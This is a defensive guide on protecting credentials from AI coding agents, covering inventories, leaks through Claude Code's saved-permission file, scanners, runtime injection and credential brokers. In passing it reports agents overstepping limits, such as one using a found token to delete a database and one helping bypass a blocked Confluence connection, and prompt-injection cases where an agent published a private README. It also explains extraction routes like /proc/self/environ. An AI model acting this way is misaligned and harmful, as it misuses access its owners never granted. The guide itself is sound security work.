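An agent can also cause harm with a secret that never reaches an outsider. The PocketOS agent, for example, used a token it had found to delete a database.

An agent can't tell from a bearer credential whether it is allowed to use it, and the file seldom includes the token's purpose. When a login fails during a task, the agent can finish the job with a working token it finds elsewhere on the disk. The assistant in the NordLayer case similarly searched the environment variables after failing to find the expected file, although TechRadar doesn't report that it used anything else it found there.

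NordLayer's second incident is less clear-cut. An employee wanted an AI assistant to retrieve pages from Confluence, the company's internal documentation site, but the approved connection appeared to block access. The employee, who may just have wanted to save time, asked whether creating an API token would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. The assistant helped with the employee's idea for getting around a restriction, whereas the agent in the PocketOS case picked up a stray credential on its own initiative.

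Noreika says this happens because agents haven't had an employee's training and don't know the company's rules. That may be true of the Confluence case, but Noreika also says that agents sometimes break specific instructions, so telling them the rules isn't a complete remedy.

The harm an agent can do with a credential it finds depends on what the credential permits. Help Net Security observes that developers often create credentials for convenience and rarely restrict them properly. On some platforms for building agents, an access token covers a whole account and every service connected to it. Limits on network access can stop an agent from sending a secret to an unknown address, but they don't stop it from using the credential at a service it is allowed to reach.

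These are individual incidents, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. They do show that protecting a secret from outsiders isn't enough if the agent can use it for something its owner would not have allowed.

### Which routes need an attacker

Only one of the five routes requires an attacker from the start. In the other four, an outsider may exploit the leak later, for example by finding a key in published code.

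| Route | Is an attacker necessary? | Who receives the secret first |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a whole file | No | The model provider, unless the model runs locally |
| Printed output | No | The model provider, unless the model runs locally |
| Commits | No | Anyone who can read the repository |
| Hostile instructions and packages | Yes | The attacker, or the public if the attacker publishes it |
| Using a found credential | No | The service for which the credential was issued |

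Chen and colleagues classified 520 faulty skills. Of these, 83 had malicious authors, and 237 leaked consistently only when someone had planted hostile instructions. The other 200 leaked in at least two of three ordinary runs, with no attacker involved. They also report that 466 skills leaked during normal execution, which is hard to reconcile with this split, so the 200 may be too low. Even if it is correct, a perfect filter against hostile text and malicious authors would have left 38% of the faulty skills leaking.

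## Finding every secret the agent can reach

Owners can only protect the secrets they know about, and a working computer usually holds more than its owner remembers. Christian (2026), in *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config*, describes opening a Claude Code settings file for a routine clean-up and finding 37 credentials in it. To prevent such surprises, the owner makes an inventory by identifying the user account the agent runs under, listing what that account can read, searching those places, and recording what each secret gives access to.

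For example, the only developer at a small web shop might want an agent to fix the checkout page, which crashes when a bank declines a card. The project's `.env` file holds five secrets: a password for a local practice database, a test key and a live key for the payment company, a key for cloud storage, and a key that signs customers' login sessions. A GitHub token is in the developer's home directory.

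### The agent's account and its files

The developer runs `id` in the terminal where they normally start the agent. This command prints the current user account and its groups. If the harness runs directly on a laptop, the account is nearly always the developer's own. Some groups carry extra rights. On Linux, for example, members of the `docker` group can start a container with the whole disk attached, so in effect they can read every file on the machine. An agent in a container or on a hosted machine has access to different files, so the developer has to run `id` there instead.

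The next step is to list every file the account can read, which `find / -type f -readable` does on Linux. The list will be too long to read in full, but a glance at the top-level folders may turn up a backup disk, a synchronised work folder or a forgotten copy of the project. The list should include files behind deny rules, at least until the developer has tested that the rules work.

A program can search every file the agent can reach. In Help Net Security's *How security teams are getting credential visibility into developer endpoints* (2026), GitGuardian claims that its scanner searches 500,000 files in under three minutes without sending any credential off the machine in readable form. The developer should run the search rather than ask the agent to do it, because any secret in the output would enter the agent's context window. GitGuardian also offers instructions for agents to run its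 scanner, but letting an agent do so is safe only if the output hides the values.

### Places to search

Seven kinds of places deserve a look. The file names below are common ones, and other tools use their own.

| Place | What to check |
|---|---|
| Project files | `.env` and variants such as `.env.production`, settings files, test scripts |
| Credential folders in the home directory | `.aws`, `.ssh`, `.npmrc`, `.docker/config.json`, `.config/gh` |
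| Shell history | `.bash_history` or `.zsh_history` |
| Environment variables | The output of `env` in the terminal that starts the agent |
| Git history | Every branch and every earlier version, including deleted files |
| Tool-server configuration | `.mcp.json`, `.cursor/mcp.json` and similar files |
| Files that agents write | `.claude`, `.cursor`, `.gemini` and `.specstory` folders, transcripts, memory files, handover notes |

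Some search programs skip files that often hold secrets. For example, `rg` ignores hidden files and anything listed in `.gitignore` by default, so a plain search of the web shop's folder would miss `.env`.

Environment variables belong in the inventory even if the harness removes them before it runs a command. On Linux, a running program can read its own variables as a file at `/proc/self/environ`. Microsoft (2026) found that the version of Claude Code for automated GitHub jobs could remove secrets from the environment of shell commands, but its file-reading tool could still open this file and read the Anthropic API key. Anthropic blocked access to sensitive files like this one in version 2.1.128.

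People also put secrets in the instruction files they write for agents. Radware's *The New .env* reports hundreds of public GitHub projects with a working password or key in one of these files. An agent normally reads its instructions at the start of a session, so a key there reaches the model before it starts work.

Git history needs a separate search because an ordinary file search covers only the current versions of files. The command `git log --all --oneline -- .env` lists every commit on any branch that changed `.env`. If it prints nothing, nobody has committed a file at that path, though the same secrets may have entered the history through another file.

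Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* describes a GitGuardian test of whether an agent would look for secrets in old commits. GitGuardian's researchers placed nine credentials in the configuration files, history and side branches of a simulated repository. They then gave the repository to an agent built with ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing the security of systems by attacking them. This version had no secrets scanner. Some prompts asked for exposed secrets, and others only asked for an assessment of the repository's security.

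The agent found eight of the nine credentials in every run where it investigated. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt didn't mention credentials, and it used only `git` and the text-search command `grep`. One of the eight was a cloud key that the researchers had added in one commit and deleted in the next.

The ARTEX test shows that an agent with a reason to look for secrets can find them without special tools. ARTEX is built to find weaknesses, so the test doesn't show that an agent repairing a checkout page would search the history unasked. A secret in a deleted line, on a side branch or in a file with an obscure name can still be found, so it stays on the inventory until its owner has revoked it.

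### Tool-server configuration

Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving agents extra tools. A program called an MCP server might let an agent query a database or read an issue tracker, and the server usually needs a credential. The user lists the servers in a configuration file, and the simplest way to supply the credential is to paste it there. Teams often commit these files so that everyone has the same tools.

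Hush Security, a company that sells credential management, analysed about 82,000 such files from public GitHub repositories. According to Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* (2026), the researchers searched for the file names that major coding agents use and examined each place where a credential could go. They found the credential itself in 12% of these places. Others were empty, held a placeholder, or referred to an environment variable or a secrets manager.

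The 12% figure is a share of slots, not of files or their owners. Hush calls its results lower bounds because GitHub's search leaves out forks and side branches and limits the number of results. That description is reasonable for the total number of exposed credentials, but the percentage could be too high or too low. Hush also didn't try to log in with anything it found. In a separate count of MCP files on public GitHub, GitGuardian reports 24,008 secrets, of which it verified 2,117, or about 9%, as valid.

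Hush's findings on the credentials' scope and expiry matter more for an inventory. Of the credentials whose scope Hush could classify, 53% gave access to a whole organisation, account, workspace or database. Of the credentials with a defined expiry policy, 80% did not expire by default. A forgotten MCP file may therefore hold a credential that has broad access and never expires.

The researchers also searched up to seven earlier versions of each of 7,681 configurations that contained credentials, and in 243 of them they found a secret that someone had removed from the current version.

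The developer should also trace references to secrets stored elsewhere. If an MCP configuration file takes its database password from an environment variable, the file itself doesn't expose the password, but the variable is often set in a `.env` file or a shell startup script.

### Passwords saved by "don't ask again"

Agents also create copies that nobody decided to make. Suppose that the web shop's agent has read `.env` and wants to look at a failed order. It proposes a command that gives the database password to `psql`, a program for querying databases. Claude Code asks the developer for permission, and the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again". The harness then saves a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json`, inside the project folder:

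```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(npm test *)",
      "Bash(PGPASSWORD=sunshine1 psql -h localhost shop)"
    ]
  }
}
```

The first rule is a pattern that covers any command beginning with `npm test`. The second is one exact command that includes the password. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) explains that the permission prompt sometimes offers a pattern and sometimes the exact command. When it offers the exact command, Claude Code saves the whole command as plain text, so the developer now has a second copy of the password in a file that looks like a list of preferences.

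Claude Code tries to keep this file out of Git. When it first writes the file in a repository, it adds the file's name to the user's global exclude list, which applies to every repository on that computer. According to the Apiiro report that Cybernews quotes, the list doesn't protect a clone on another machine, a folder that becomes a repository later, or a file that someone has already committed.

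The Hacker News reports that in early November 2026 Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of the file in 103,617 GitHub repositories, and that 1,122 copies, or 1.1%, held at least one secret. Apiiro counted a value as a secret if it matched a known key format, or if it was a password or token next to the address of a public server. In both cases, an AI reviewer also had to agree. The web shop's saved password would not count by this definition, because it opens only a database on the developer's own laptop.

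The 1,122 files contained 1,379 different secrets. More than a third gave direct access to a database. Others included 43 logins to public servers, 42 tokens for GitHub, GitLab and npm, and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. In half of the affected repositories, the file had been public for at least 217 days.

A search of only the current files would have missed 734 secrets that remained only in earlier versions, usually because someone had deleted the file. According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, Apiiro's total reached 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories once it added these earlier versions, a settings file that teams share deliberately, and saved transcripts of conversations with agents.

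Apiiro did not test any of the secrets by logging in, so the number that still worked is unknown. One organisation it notified confirmed that its key had been live. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports a different count by GitGuardian, which covered everything published between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, including anything since removed. GitGuardian found 31,088 distinct credentials, of which 5,343 (about 17%) worked when it detected them.

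Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on the discussion forum Hacker News that Claude Code had not historically removed secrets from what it saved, iTnews reports. He said his team would try ways to prevent this, including basic secret scanning. He also recommended auto mode, which spares users from maintaining lists of allowed commands. When a reader pointed out that the same exposure could occur in auto mode, Cherny agreed.

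GitGuardian examined about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret inside a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt produces, according to Infobae. This is evidence against Cherny, who also argued that people must have created the exposed files by hand because Claude Code excludes the file from Git when it creates it. The gaps in the exclude list are enough to explain how files that Claude Code wrote became public.

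The problem seems to have shrunk. GitGuardian's monthly count fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, though the company says it doesn't know why. Apiiro still reproduced the behaviour with Anthropic's recent models Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and attributes it to the harness, not the model. Even if a later version fixes it, rules saved by earlier versions may remain on disk, so anyone who has used Claude Code should check the file.

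Even if the file is kept out of Git, it can still end up in other things made from the project folder, such as npm packages. Lakera, a security company, monitored about 46,500 new and updated npm packages and found `settings.local.json` in 428 of them. Thirty-three of those files, in 30 packages, contained credentials. Some of the credentials were npm publishing tokens, the kind used to start the s1ngularity attack.

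Some of the credentials in Lakera's files were only test logins for local development accounts. Lakera's report does not call the credentials live, although TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) does. The test logins may partly explain why one in 13 of Lakera's files contained a credential, compared with about one in 90 of Apiiro's. Lakera's files also came from people who publish packages, who may type tokens into commands more often than other developers do.

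### What pattern scanners miss

A developer can search for secrets with a scanner such as Gitleaks or TruffleHog, two widely used free programs, but either one can miss many of them. Apiiro ran both on 1,122 files in which it had found secrets. Gitleaks flagged 564 files and TruffleHog 643, iTnews reports, so each missed more than 40%. Together they caught 907 files, or 81%, and missed 215.

The true miss rate could be even higher. Apiiro's own method had found a secret in each of these files, so the figures exclude any secret that Apiiro also missed. A scanner also got credit for flagging a file even if it found only one of several secrets there.

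Scanners do well with keys that have a recognisable form. GitHub tokens may begin with `ghp_`, for example, and many Amazon keys with `AKIA`. For other values, a scanner can measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, which for a string is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are the character i. A string of one repeated letter scores 0 bits per character, and a string of 16 different characters scores 4. Long random keys tend to score high, so a scanner can flag strings above some threshold.

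A password that a person chose may look no more random than an ordinary word. The web shop's `sunshine1` scores 2.73 bits per character, and the word `checkout` scores 2.75. A threshold low enough to catch the password would also flag much of the source code. Hush had the same difficulty with MCP files, where 55% of the hardcoded secrets had no format that identified the provider. Hush also looked at the name next to each value, its length and the kinds of characters in it.

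The text around a password is often the better clue. Apiiro lists several strings that come just before one in a command: `PGPASSWORD=`, `sshpass -p`, `mysql -p`, and the bearer header of a web request. The developer can search the agent's folder for them like this:

```
grep -rlE 'PGPASSWORD=|sshpass -p|mysql -p|Authorization: Bearer' .claude/
```

With `-l`, `grep` prints only the names of matching files, so the passwords don't appear on the screen or in a log. `git log --all --oneline -G'PGPASSWORD='` lists the commits that added or removed a line containing `PGPASSWORD=`.

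Reading the approved commands in full is also worthwhile, since there may be only a few dozen. *AI 寫程式的代理人把密碼 commit 進 repo* (toolpotion, 2026), a guide on a Taiwanese developer forum, gives a command that prints them one per line: `jq -r '.permissions.allow[]' .claude/settings.local.json`. The output will include any passwords in those commands, so the developer should run it outside an agent session.

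Once the developer knows some secrets, they can search for copies of those exact values, whatever their format. They put the values in a temporary file, because typing a password into the search command would add it to the shell history. The file has one value per line and no blank lines. They run `grep -rlFf` with the name of that file and the folder to search, then delete the file. This search finds the database password in `settings.local.json`, which a scanner might miss, but it misses copies inside compressed or encrypted files.

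### Recording what each secret opens

The developer needs more than a list of file names to decide what to do. GitGuardian contrasts a valid key to a production system, committed by an agent six days ago, with an expired test key from three years earlier. A scanner may report both the same way, but only the first is urgent. The developer should record four things about each secret.

- The owner is the person who can cancel it. In a company this may not be the person whose laptop holds the copy.
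- The scope is what the credential permits. The developer should look it up at the service that issued it, because memory is a poor guide, as Crane found with the PocketOS token.
- The expiry is the date on which it stops working by itself, if there is one. Many secrets have none. Of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.
- The need is whether the agent's present task depends on it.

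The record should name each secret without including its value, or it becomes another file to protect. It should also be dated. GitGuardian's *Developer laptops are the credential store attackers are picking through in 2026* (2026) argues that people who know what was on a machine on a given day recover faster from an attack. The same announcement recommends ranking credentials by what they open rather than where they were found. GitGuardian sells a product that makes such lists, but the advice also applies to a list kept by hand.

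In the web shop, the developer owns all six secrets. The search also found two extra copies. The entries for scope and expiry are examples, since these vary by service and the user can often choose them.

| Secret | Location | Scope | Expiry | Needed to repair the checkout page? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local database password | `.env`, with a copy in `settings.local.json` | Practice data on the laptop | None | Yes, the shop can't start without it |
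| Payment test key | `.env` | Simulated payments | None | Yes, to imitate a declined card |
| Payment live key | `.env` | Real charges, refunds and customers' payment records | None | No |
| Cloud storage key | `.env`, with a copy in the shell history | Reading, changing and deleting every stored file, including invoices | None | No |
| Session signing key | `.env` | Logging in as any customer, because the live shop uses the same key | None | No, a random value works on the laptop |
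| GitHub token | Home directory | Every repository that the developer can change | None | No, the developer can upload the repair |

The GitHub token is easy to underrate because it isn't part of the shop. Binarly's *Containers Don't Keep Secrets* (2026), a study of credentials in published software images, describes one leaked GitHub token with administrative access to 45 repositories. A thief with a token like that could change the code in every repository it covers.

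The task needs only two of the six secrets, and those two could do the least damage. The other four are within the agent's reach only because the developer once found it convenient to keep them there, and moving them elsewhere would not affect the repair. Only the shop's own program needs the remaining two, which it uses to open the database and contact the payment company, so the model can repair the page without seeing either value.

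## Moving keys out of the files an agent can read

The four secrets that the checkout repair doesn't need should be out of the agent's reach before the session starts. Amazon's guide *SEC02-BP03 Store and use secrets securely* sums up the work as "remove, replace, and rotate". AWS, Amazon's cloud division, reasons that the safest credential is one nobody has to store. It wrote the guide for programs running on servers. A developer who shares a laptop with an agent can also move the secret to a machine or account that the agent can't read.

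### Four decisions for each secret

The developer should first check whether anything still uses the secret. If nothing does, they should cancel it at the service that issued it and then delete the copies. If they only deleted the line in `.env`, copies in the shell history or in Git would still work.

If the program needs a value but not the real one, the developer can substitute a harmless one. The shop can't log anyone in without a session signing key, but on the laptop any random string will do, such as one generated by `openssl rand -hex 32`. A development value is harmless only if it gives no access to real data or systems. A development password is not harmless if it also works on the live database, or if it opens a practice database filled with a copy of last month's orders, which contains customers' addresses.

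Some secrets have no substitute because the live shop depends on them, but they can move to the machine that runs it. A secret the developer needs personally, such as the GitHub token, can stay on the laptop in a user account that the agent doesn't use.

The developer leaves within reach only the secrets that the agent needs for its task, and reduces what they permit and how long they last.

Moving an old key does little to protect it if an agent may already have read it, because copies may remain in transcripts and with the model provider. The developer should issue a new key, put it directly in the new location, check that the live shop works with it, and only then revoke the old one.

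### Comparing places by one test

A storage location protects a secret from an agent only if processes running as the agent's user can't obtain it. Encrypting the secret doesn't help if a command run from that account prints it.

| Storage | Can a process running as the agent's user obtain the value? |
|---|---|
| Encrypted file with its key nearby | Yes, by running the developer's own decryption command |
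| Operating-system keychain | Often, though some systems ask the user first |
| Secrets manager with a logged-in command-line tool | Yes, for every secret that the login covers |
| Separate user account | No, unless the agent's account can read the other account's files or gain administrator rights |
| Remote deployment platform | No, unless the laptop also holds a login or token for the platform |
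| Hardware key | No, but the process may be able to use the key |

Unlike a plain `.env`, an encrypted file is safe to commit to Git or put in a backup. But encryption doesn't protect secrets from a program on the same computer that can read the decryption key.

Keychains differ in which programs they let read a stored key. On a typical Linux desktop, the keychain opens when the user logs in, and any program the user runs can then request its contents. For each item, macOS keeps a list of the programs that may read it without asking the user. If a developer saves a key with Apple's `security` command, that command goes on the list, so an agent with shell access can also run `security` and print the key.

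A deployment platform, the service that runs the live shop, stores secrets in its settings and passes them to the program on its own servers. But if the developer is logged in to the platform's command-line tool on the laptop, an agent may be able to list the secrets or deploy a small program that prints them. The token that the PocketOS agent found was for a hosting platform.

A hardware key is a device or chip that stores a private key and makes signatures internally, so no program can copy the key out. An agent could still use it to sign a login. Some devices limit this by requiring a touch for each signature, but the touch doesn't show the user what they are approving. Hardware keys work well for SSH logins but can't replace an ordinary API key, because the client has to send the API key itself to the service.

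Masaryk University's *Secrets Management In a Software Development Lifecycle*, a guide that draws on advice from the security non-profit OWASP, argues that none of these tools can make extraction impossible, because a secret always sits on a disk or in memory somewhere. The aim is therefore to make extraction hard. That is true for an attacker who can take over any machine. But an agent with only one user's rights on one laptop can't reach a secret on another machine unless something on the laptop gives it access.

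*Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?*, published by Auth0, which sells login services, applies a looser test. Secrets may be stored on the agent's machine, and the agent's process may read them, as long as they stay out of the context window. In Auth0's example, an agent has a tool that sends phone notifications. The model chooses the recipient and the message, and fixed code fetches the key from an environment variable. This works if the model can only call such tools. A coding agent with a shell can run `env`, which puts the key into the context window.

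### Runtime injection

Runtime injection means giving a program a secret when it starts, so no project file has to contain the secret. Bitwarden's *Your coding agent can read your .env file* demonstrates this with the company's own secrets manager, a service that stores secrets encrypted and releases them to authorised callers. Runtime injection works as follows in the web shop.

1. The developer saves the shop's secrets in the manager and creates a machine account, a login for programs, that can read only those secrets.
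2. The manager issues an access token for the account. The developer sets it as the environment variable `BWS_ACCESS_TOKEN` in one terminal.
3. In that terminal, the developer runs `bws run -- 'npm start'`.
4. The `bws` tool presents the token, fetches the secrets and starts the shop with them as environment variables.
5. The shop reads the variables as it did before, so its code needs no changes. When the shop stops, its environment disappears.

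The common mistake is to start the agent, rather than the shop, this way. If the developer runs `bws run -- 'claude'`, Claude Code receives every secret and normally passes them on to each command it runs. The secrets have moved from a file to the agent's environment, where `env` prints them all.

*Codex CLI Secrets Defence* (Vaughan, 2026) recommends agent-env for removing secrets from the disk. The tool loads them from an encrypted or plain file and then replaces itself with the agent, which keeps them as environment variables. This protects against someone who later searches the disk, but OpenAI warns in *Sandbox security* that injecting a stored secret into an agent's environment still exposes it to the code the agent writes.

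Attackers can exploit the same inheritance. According to GitGuardian, Wiz disclosed a flaw in June 2026 in Amazon Q Developer, an AI extension for a popular code editor. When a developer opened a project, the extension started any MCP server listed in the project's configuration without asking. The server inherited the developer's environment, including live AWS keys and session tokens. In its demonstration, Wiz used these credentials to identify the developer's cloud account and sent the result to an outside server. Amazon has since added the missing consent step.

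A harness can filter environment variables before it runs a command. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (2026) describes a Codex setting that removes variables whose names contain `KEY`, `SECRET` or `TOKEN`, unless the user turns the filter off. The filter checks only names, so `DATABASE_URL` and `PGPASSWORD` would pass through even though both usually contain a password. A user can add names to the filter or, more safely, list the few variables that commands may receive. They can check the result by asking the agent to run `bash -c 'compgen -e'`, which prints the variables' names without their values. Vaughan points out that none of this stops Codex from opening a `.env` file as text.

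Using two terminals is safer. The developer starts the shop with its secrets in one and starts the agent in the other, without the access token. If a shell startup file sets the token, both terminals will have it, and the agent can run `bws` itself. Bitwarden acknowledges that an agent might expose the token and argues that the damage would be limited to the secrets the machine account can read. Narrowing the account's access helps, but the secrets it can still read are the ones the developer was trying to protect.

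Even with two terminals, the agent can still get the secrets in two ways. First, on Linux, a process can usually read the environment of another process belonging to the same user through the `/proc` folder. Running the shop under a different account, or the agent in a separate container, prevents this. Second, the agent can edit the shop's code. If it adds a line that prints the configuration, the shop will print its secrets the next time it starts, and the agent may read them in the log. Developers should therefore never give live secrets to a program while an agent is changing its code.

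A secrets manager offers no protection if the agent can call it. *OpenAI Codex*, a page from the secrets manager company Phase, explains how to let Codex list, create and delete secrets. The recommended setting replaces secret values with `[REDACTED]` in listings. But Codex can also run processes with the secrets injected, so unless Phase filters the processes' output, Codex could run `env` and see the values. The developer can test any secrets manager by opening a terminal as the agent's user and requesting a throwaway secret. If the value appears without a password or other approval, the agent can get it too.

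### What hosted coding agents withhold

Codex and GitHub's Copilot can also work on their companies' servers, where the user chooses which secrets to supply. The two products use the word "secret" differently, so a user who switches between them could easily expose a key by mistake.

OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes a Codex task as having a setup phase, which installs software, and an agent phase, in which the model works. Codex makes secrets available only to the setup scripts and removes them before the agent phase, while ordinary environment variables stay for the whole task. A token that downloads private packages is well suited to being stored as a secret, since the agent needs the packages but not the token.

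A setup script can undo the protection by saving a secret to disk, where the agent can read it. This happens if the script writes the secret to `~/.bashrc`, the startup file where OpenAI tells users to put variables that should last into the agent phase, or if it runs an installer that saves its login. Codex caches the prepared container for up to 12 hours, and on business plans everyone with access to the environment shares the cache, so a token left on disk may reach other people's tasks too.

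GitHub's *More flexible secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced a category called Agents secrets on 8 May. According to GitHub's *Configure secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent*, the agent receives these secrets as environment variables throughout the task, except those whose names begin with `COPILOT_MCP_`, which go only to MCP servers. GitHub hides the values in session logs, but the agent can still use them.

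Copilot can't read a project's secrets for GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. GitHub's *Build guardrails* therefore advises teams to keep anything Copilot shouldn't see in those Actions secrets. An organisation can share an Agents secret across all its repositories, which saves work and gives every Copilot task in those repositories the same key.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a stricter design for agents that run as unsupervised automated jobs, meant to give them no access to secrets at all. By default, every process in such a job can read the same environment variables and configuration files. GitHub puts the agent in its own container and keeps the credentials in other containers, which make authenticated requests for it. The agent still needs compilers and other tools from the host machine, so GitHub lets it read the host's files but covers selected folders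 with empty ones. A secret in a folder left uncovered would still be readable.

An agent without secrets may still have too much access. GitGuardian reports that in July 2026, researchers at Noma Labs posted a public issue containing instructions for one of these agents. The agent fetched the README of a private repository and published it in a comment. The researchers didn't need a credential because the agent already had access to the organisation's private repositories.

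### Scope, lifetime and the exposure window

Scope limits what a thief can do with a credential, and lifetime limits how long they can do it. The exposure window W measures the second:

W = min(R, E) − C

C is when someone copies the credential, R is when its owner revokes it, and E is when it expires. A permanent key has no E, so the window stays open until the owner revokes the key.

Suppose a thief copies a permanent key at noon on Monday. The owner notices 72 hours later and revokes it at once, so W is 72 hours. If the thief had copied a one-hour token issued at 11:40, the token would have expired at 12:40 and W would have been 40 minutes. W could not have exceeded an hour even if nobody had noticed the theft.

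Neither the key nor the token stops a thief who acts within minutes. Someone who needs five minutes to download the customer records will succeed with the key and almost certainly with the token, because a token stolen at a random moment in its hour has only a 1 in 12 chance of expiring in less than five minutes. That chance is even smaller if the agent requests a fresh token at the start of each job and exposes it immediately.

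A short lifetime helps most when a secret leaks by accident and a stranger finds it later. Many of the settings files in which Apiiro found secrets had been public for months, so a one-hour token in them would have expired long before Apiiro found it. Narrow scope helps more against a thief who uses a token before it expires. For example, a token that can only upload product photographs can't be used to download customer records.

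The formula is misleading if the thief also gets something that can produce new credentials. Many services issue a short-lived access token with a refresh token, which is used to get the next access token. If both leak, the owner has to calculate W for the refresh token, which may last for months. W also leaves out any new key the thief created with the stolen one.

### Credentials that nobody has to store

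A program that uses short-lived credentials needs a way to get them. If it gets them with a stored permanent key, that key becomes the secret to protect. Workload identity avoids this by having the program prove what it is. For an automated job that uploads invoices to cloud storage, the exchange goes like this.

1. The platform running the job gives it a signed statement that identifies it, for instance by repository and branch.
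2. The job sends the statement to the cloud provider.
3. The provider checks the signature and looks for a rule, set earlier by the owner, about what that job may do.
4. If there is one, the provider returns a temporary token with those rights.

AWS recommends this approach instead of permanent access keys, including for some programs that run outside its cloud. GitHub supports it for agents that use Claude or Gemini in its automated workflows, so the project doesn't have to store an API key for the model.

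Workload identity removes the stored key, but anything running inside the job, including an agent, can use the temporary token and has the job's rights. Workload identity also suits servers better than laptops, because a laptop usually has no platform that can verify the identity of the programs on it. A developer who logs in to a cloud service through a browser may get temporary credentials, but the command-line tool often saves them in the home directory, where an agent can use them until they expire.

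Governments have started to recommend these measures for agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the US agencies CISA and NSA and their counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advises organisations to replace permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. For high-impact actions, it recommends issuing credentials only when they are needed. Each agent should also have its own identity, so that an owner can cut off one agent without disrupting the others and can see in the logs which one acted. The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive.

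The US standards institute NIST is at an earlier stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, list existing standards that might apply to agents, among them OAuth and a workload identity system called SPIFFE. They set no rules in this draft, but ask for views on questions such as how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports over 600 formal responses. The proposed project covers agents inside companies, so it gives a developer working alone a general direction but no instructions for a laptop.

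### Tokens tied to a key

A service can also make a copied token useless by itself by requiring proof that the sender holds a matching private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), published as the internet standard RFC 9449, describes one way to do this. The program creates a public and private key pair, and the service ties the token to the public key. With every request, the program sends a short proof signed with the private key. The proof includes the web address, the type of request, the time and a unique number, so a thief can't reuse an old proof for a new request.

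WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026), from another seller of login services, claims in its subtitle that this makes token theft "a non-event". That is fair if only the token leaks, for example through a log. The protection fails if the agent can read the file containing the private key, as with an unprotected SSH key. Keeping the key in hardware prevents the agent from copying it, but an agent on the same computer might still get the hardware to sign a request. DPoP also works only with services that support it, so the owner of an ordinary API key can't add it.

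### A place for each of the web shop's secrets

The developer can now decide where each secret goes. The agent will run under a second user account on the laptop, with its own copy of the project and its own `.env` file.

| Secret | Decision | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|
| Local database password | Keep in the agent's `.env` | None |
| Payment test key | Keep in the agent's `.env` | None, apart from replacing it if it leaks |
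| Payment live key | Issue a new key, store it on the deployment platform, revoke the old one | The developer can't make refunds or investigate live payments from the laptop and must use the payment company's website |
| Cloud storage key | Revoke it. Use a local folder on the laptop and workload identity for the live shop, or a narrower key if the platform doesn't offer it | Some setup work, and faults that occur only with real cloud storage won't show up on the laptop |
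| Session signing key | Use a random value on the laptop and a new key on the deployment platform | Every customer has to log in again once |
| GitHub token | Replace it with a token for the shop's repository that expires after 30 days, and keep it in the developer's own account | The developer has to upload the agent's work and renew the token every month |

The two secrets that stay don't justify a secrets manager as long as they give access only to practice data and simulated payments, which the developer should confirm.

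Revoking the old cloud storage key also disables the copy in the shell history. The developer should log out of the deployment platform's command-line tool in the agent's account, or never log in there, because a saved login would let the agent reach the live secrets again.

Protecting the GitHub token takes the most daily effort. The agent's account must have no access to the developer's home directory. To test this, the developer runs `ls` in the agent's account with the full path of their own folder, such as `ls /home/maria/.config/gh` on Linux, and should get "Permission denied". When the agent finishes, it saves its changes as a patch, a text file listing the lines to add and remove. The developer reads the patch, applies it to their own copy of the project and uploads the result. They should run the tests in the agent's account first, because code they run in their own account can read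 the GitHub token.

Reading the patch also protects the live payment key. The live shop will run the agent's code with that key in its environment, so a line that printed or sent the configuration would expose the key even though the agent never had access to it.

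## Letting an agent use a credential it never sees

The web shop's agent can repair the checkout page without a GitHub token, but the developer then has to upload every change by hand. A credential broker would let the agent upload its own work without holding the token. The broker is a process outside the agent's reach. It either adds the real credential to the agent's requests or performs the authenticated action itself, and it returns only the result.

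### One request, step by step

Most brokers are proxies, programs that pass on other programs' network traffic. Suppose the agent has to list the shop's open pull requests, which are proposed changes awaiting review. The developer has started a broker outside the agent's sandbox and given it the GitHub token. Inside the sandbox, the variable `GITHUB_TOKEN` holds only a placeholder, a made-up string that GitHub would reject.

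1. The agent runs a command that asks GitHub for the list. The command puts the placeholder in the request's `Authorization` header, where the token would normally go.
2. The sandbox's network settings direct the request to the broker.
3. The broker checks that the request comes from the current session. Some brokers give the sandbox a temporary password for this, which works only at the broker.
4. The broker compares the destination and the action with its rules. In this case they allow the agent to read from `api.github.com` under the path of the shop's repository.
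5. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request to GitHub over an encrypted connection.
6. GitHub returns the list to the broker, which passes it to the agent.

The placeholder is needed mainly because many programs won't start without a token. Some also check the token's format, so fnox, a tool for managing secrets, lets the user choose a placeholder that matches it, according to its *Credential proxy* documentation.

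Other brokers don't need a placeholder. In ZenML's *Credential proxy*, a tutorial from a maker of machine-learning tools, an agent requests a page from a private wiki without any credential. The proxy adds the token to the request, and the wiki returns the page. If the agent contacts the wiki directly, it gets an error because only the proxy can supply the token.

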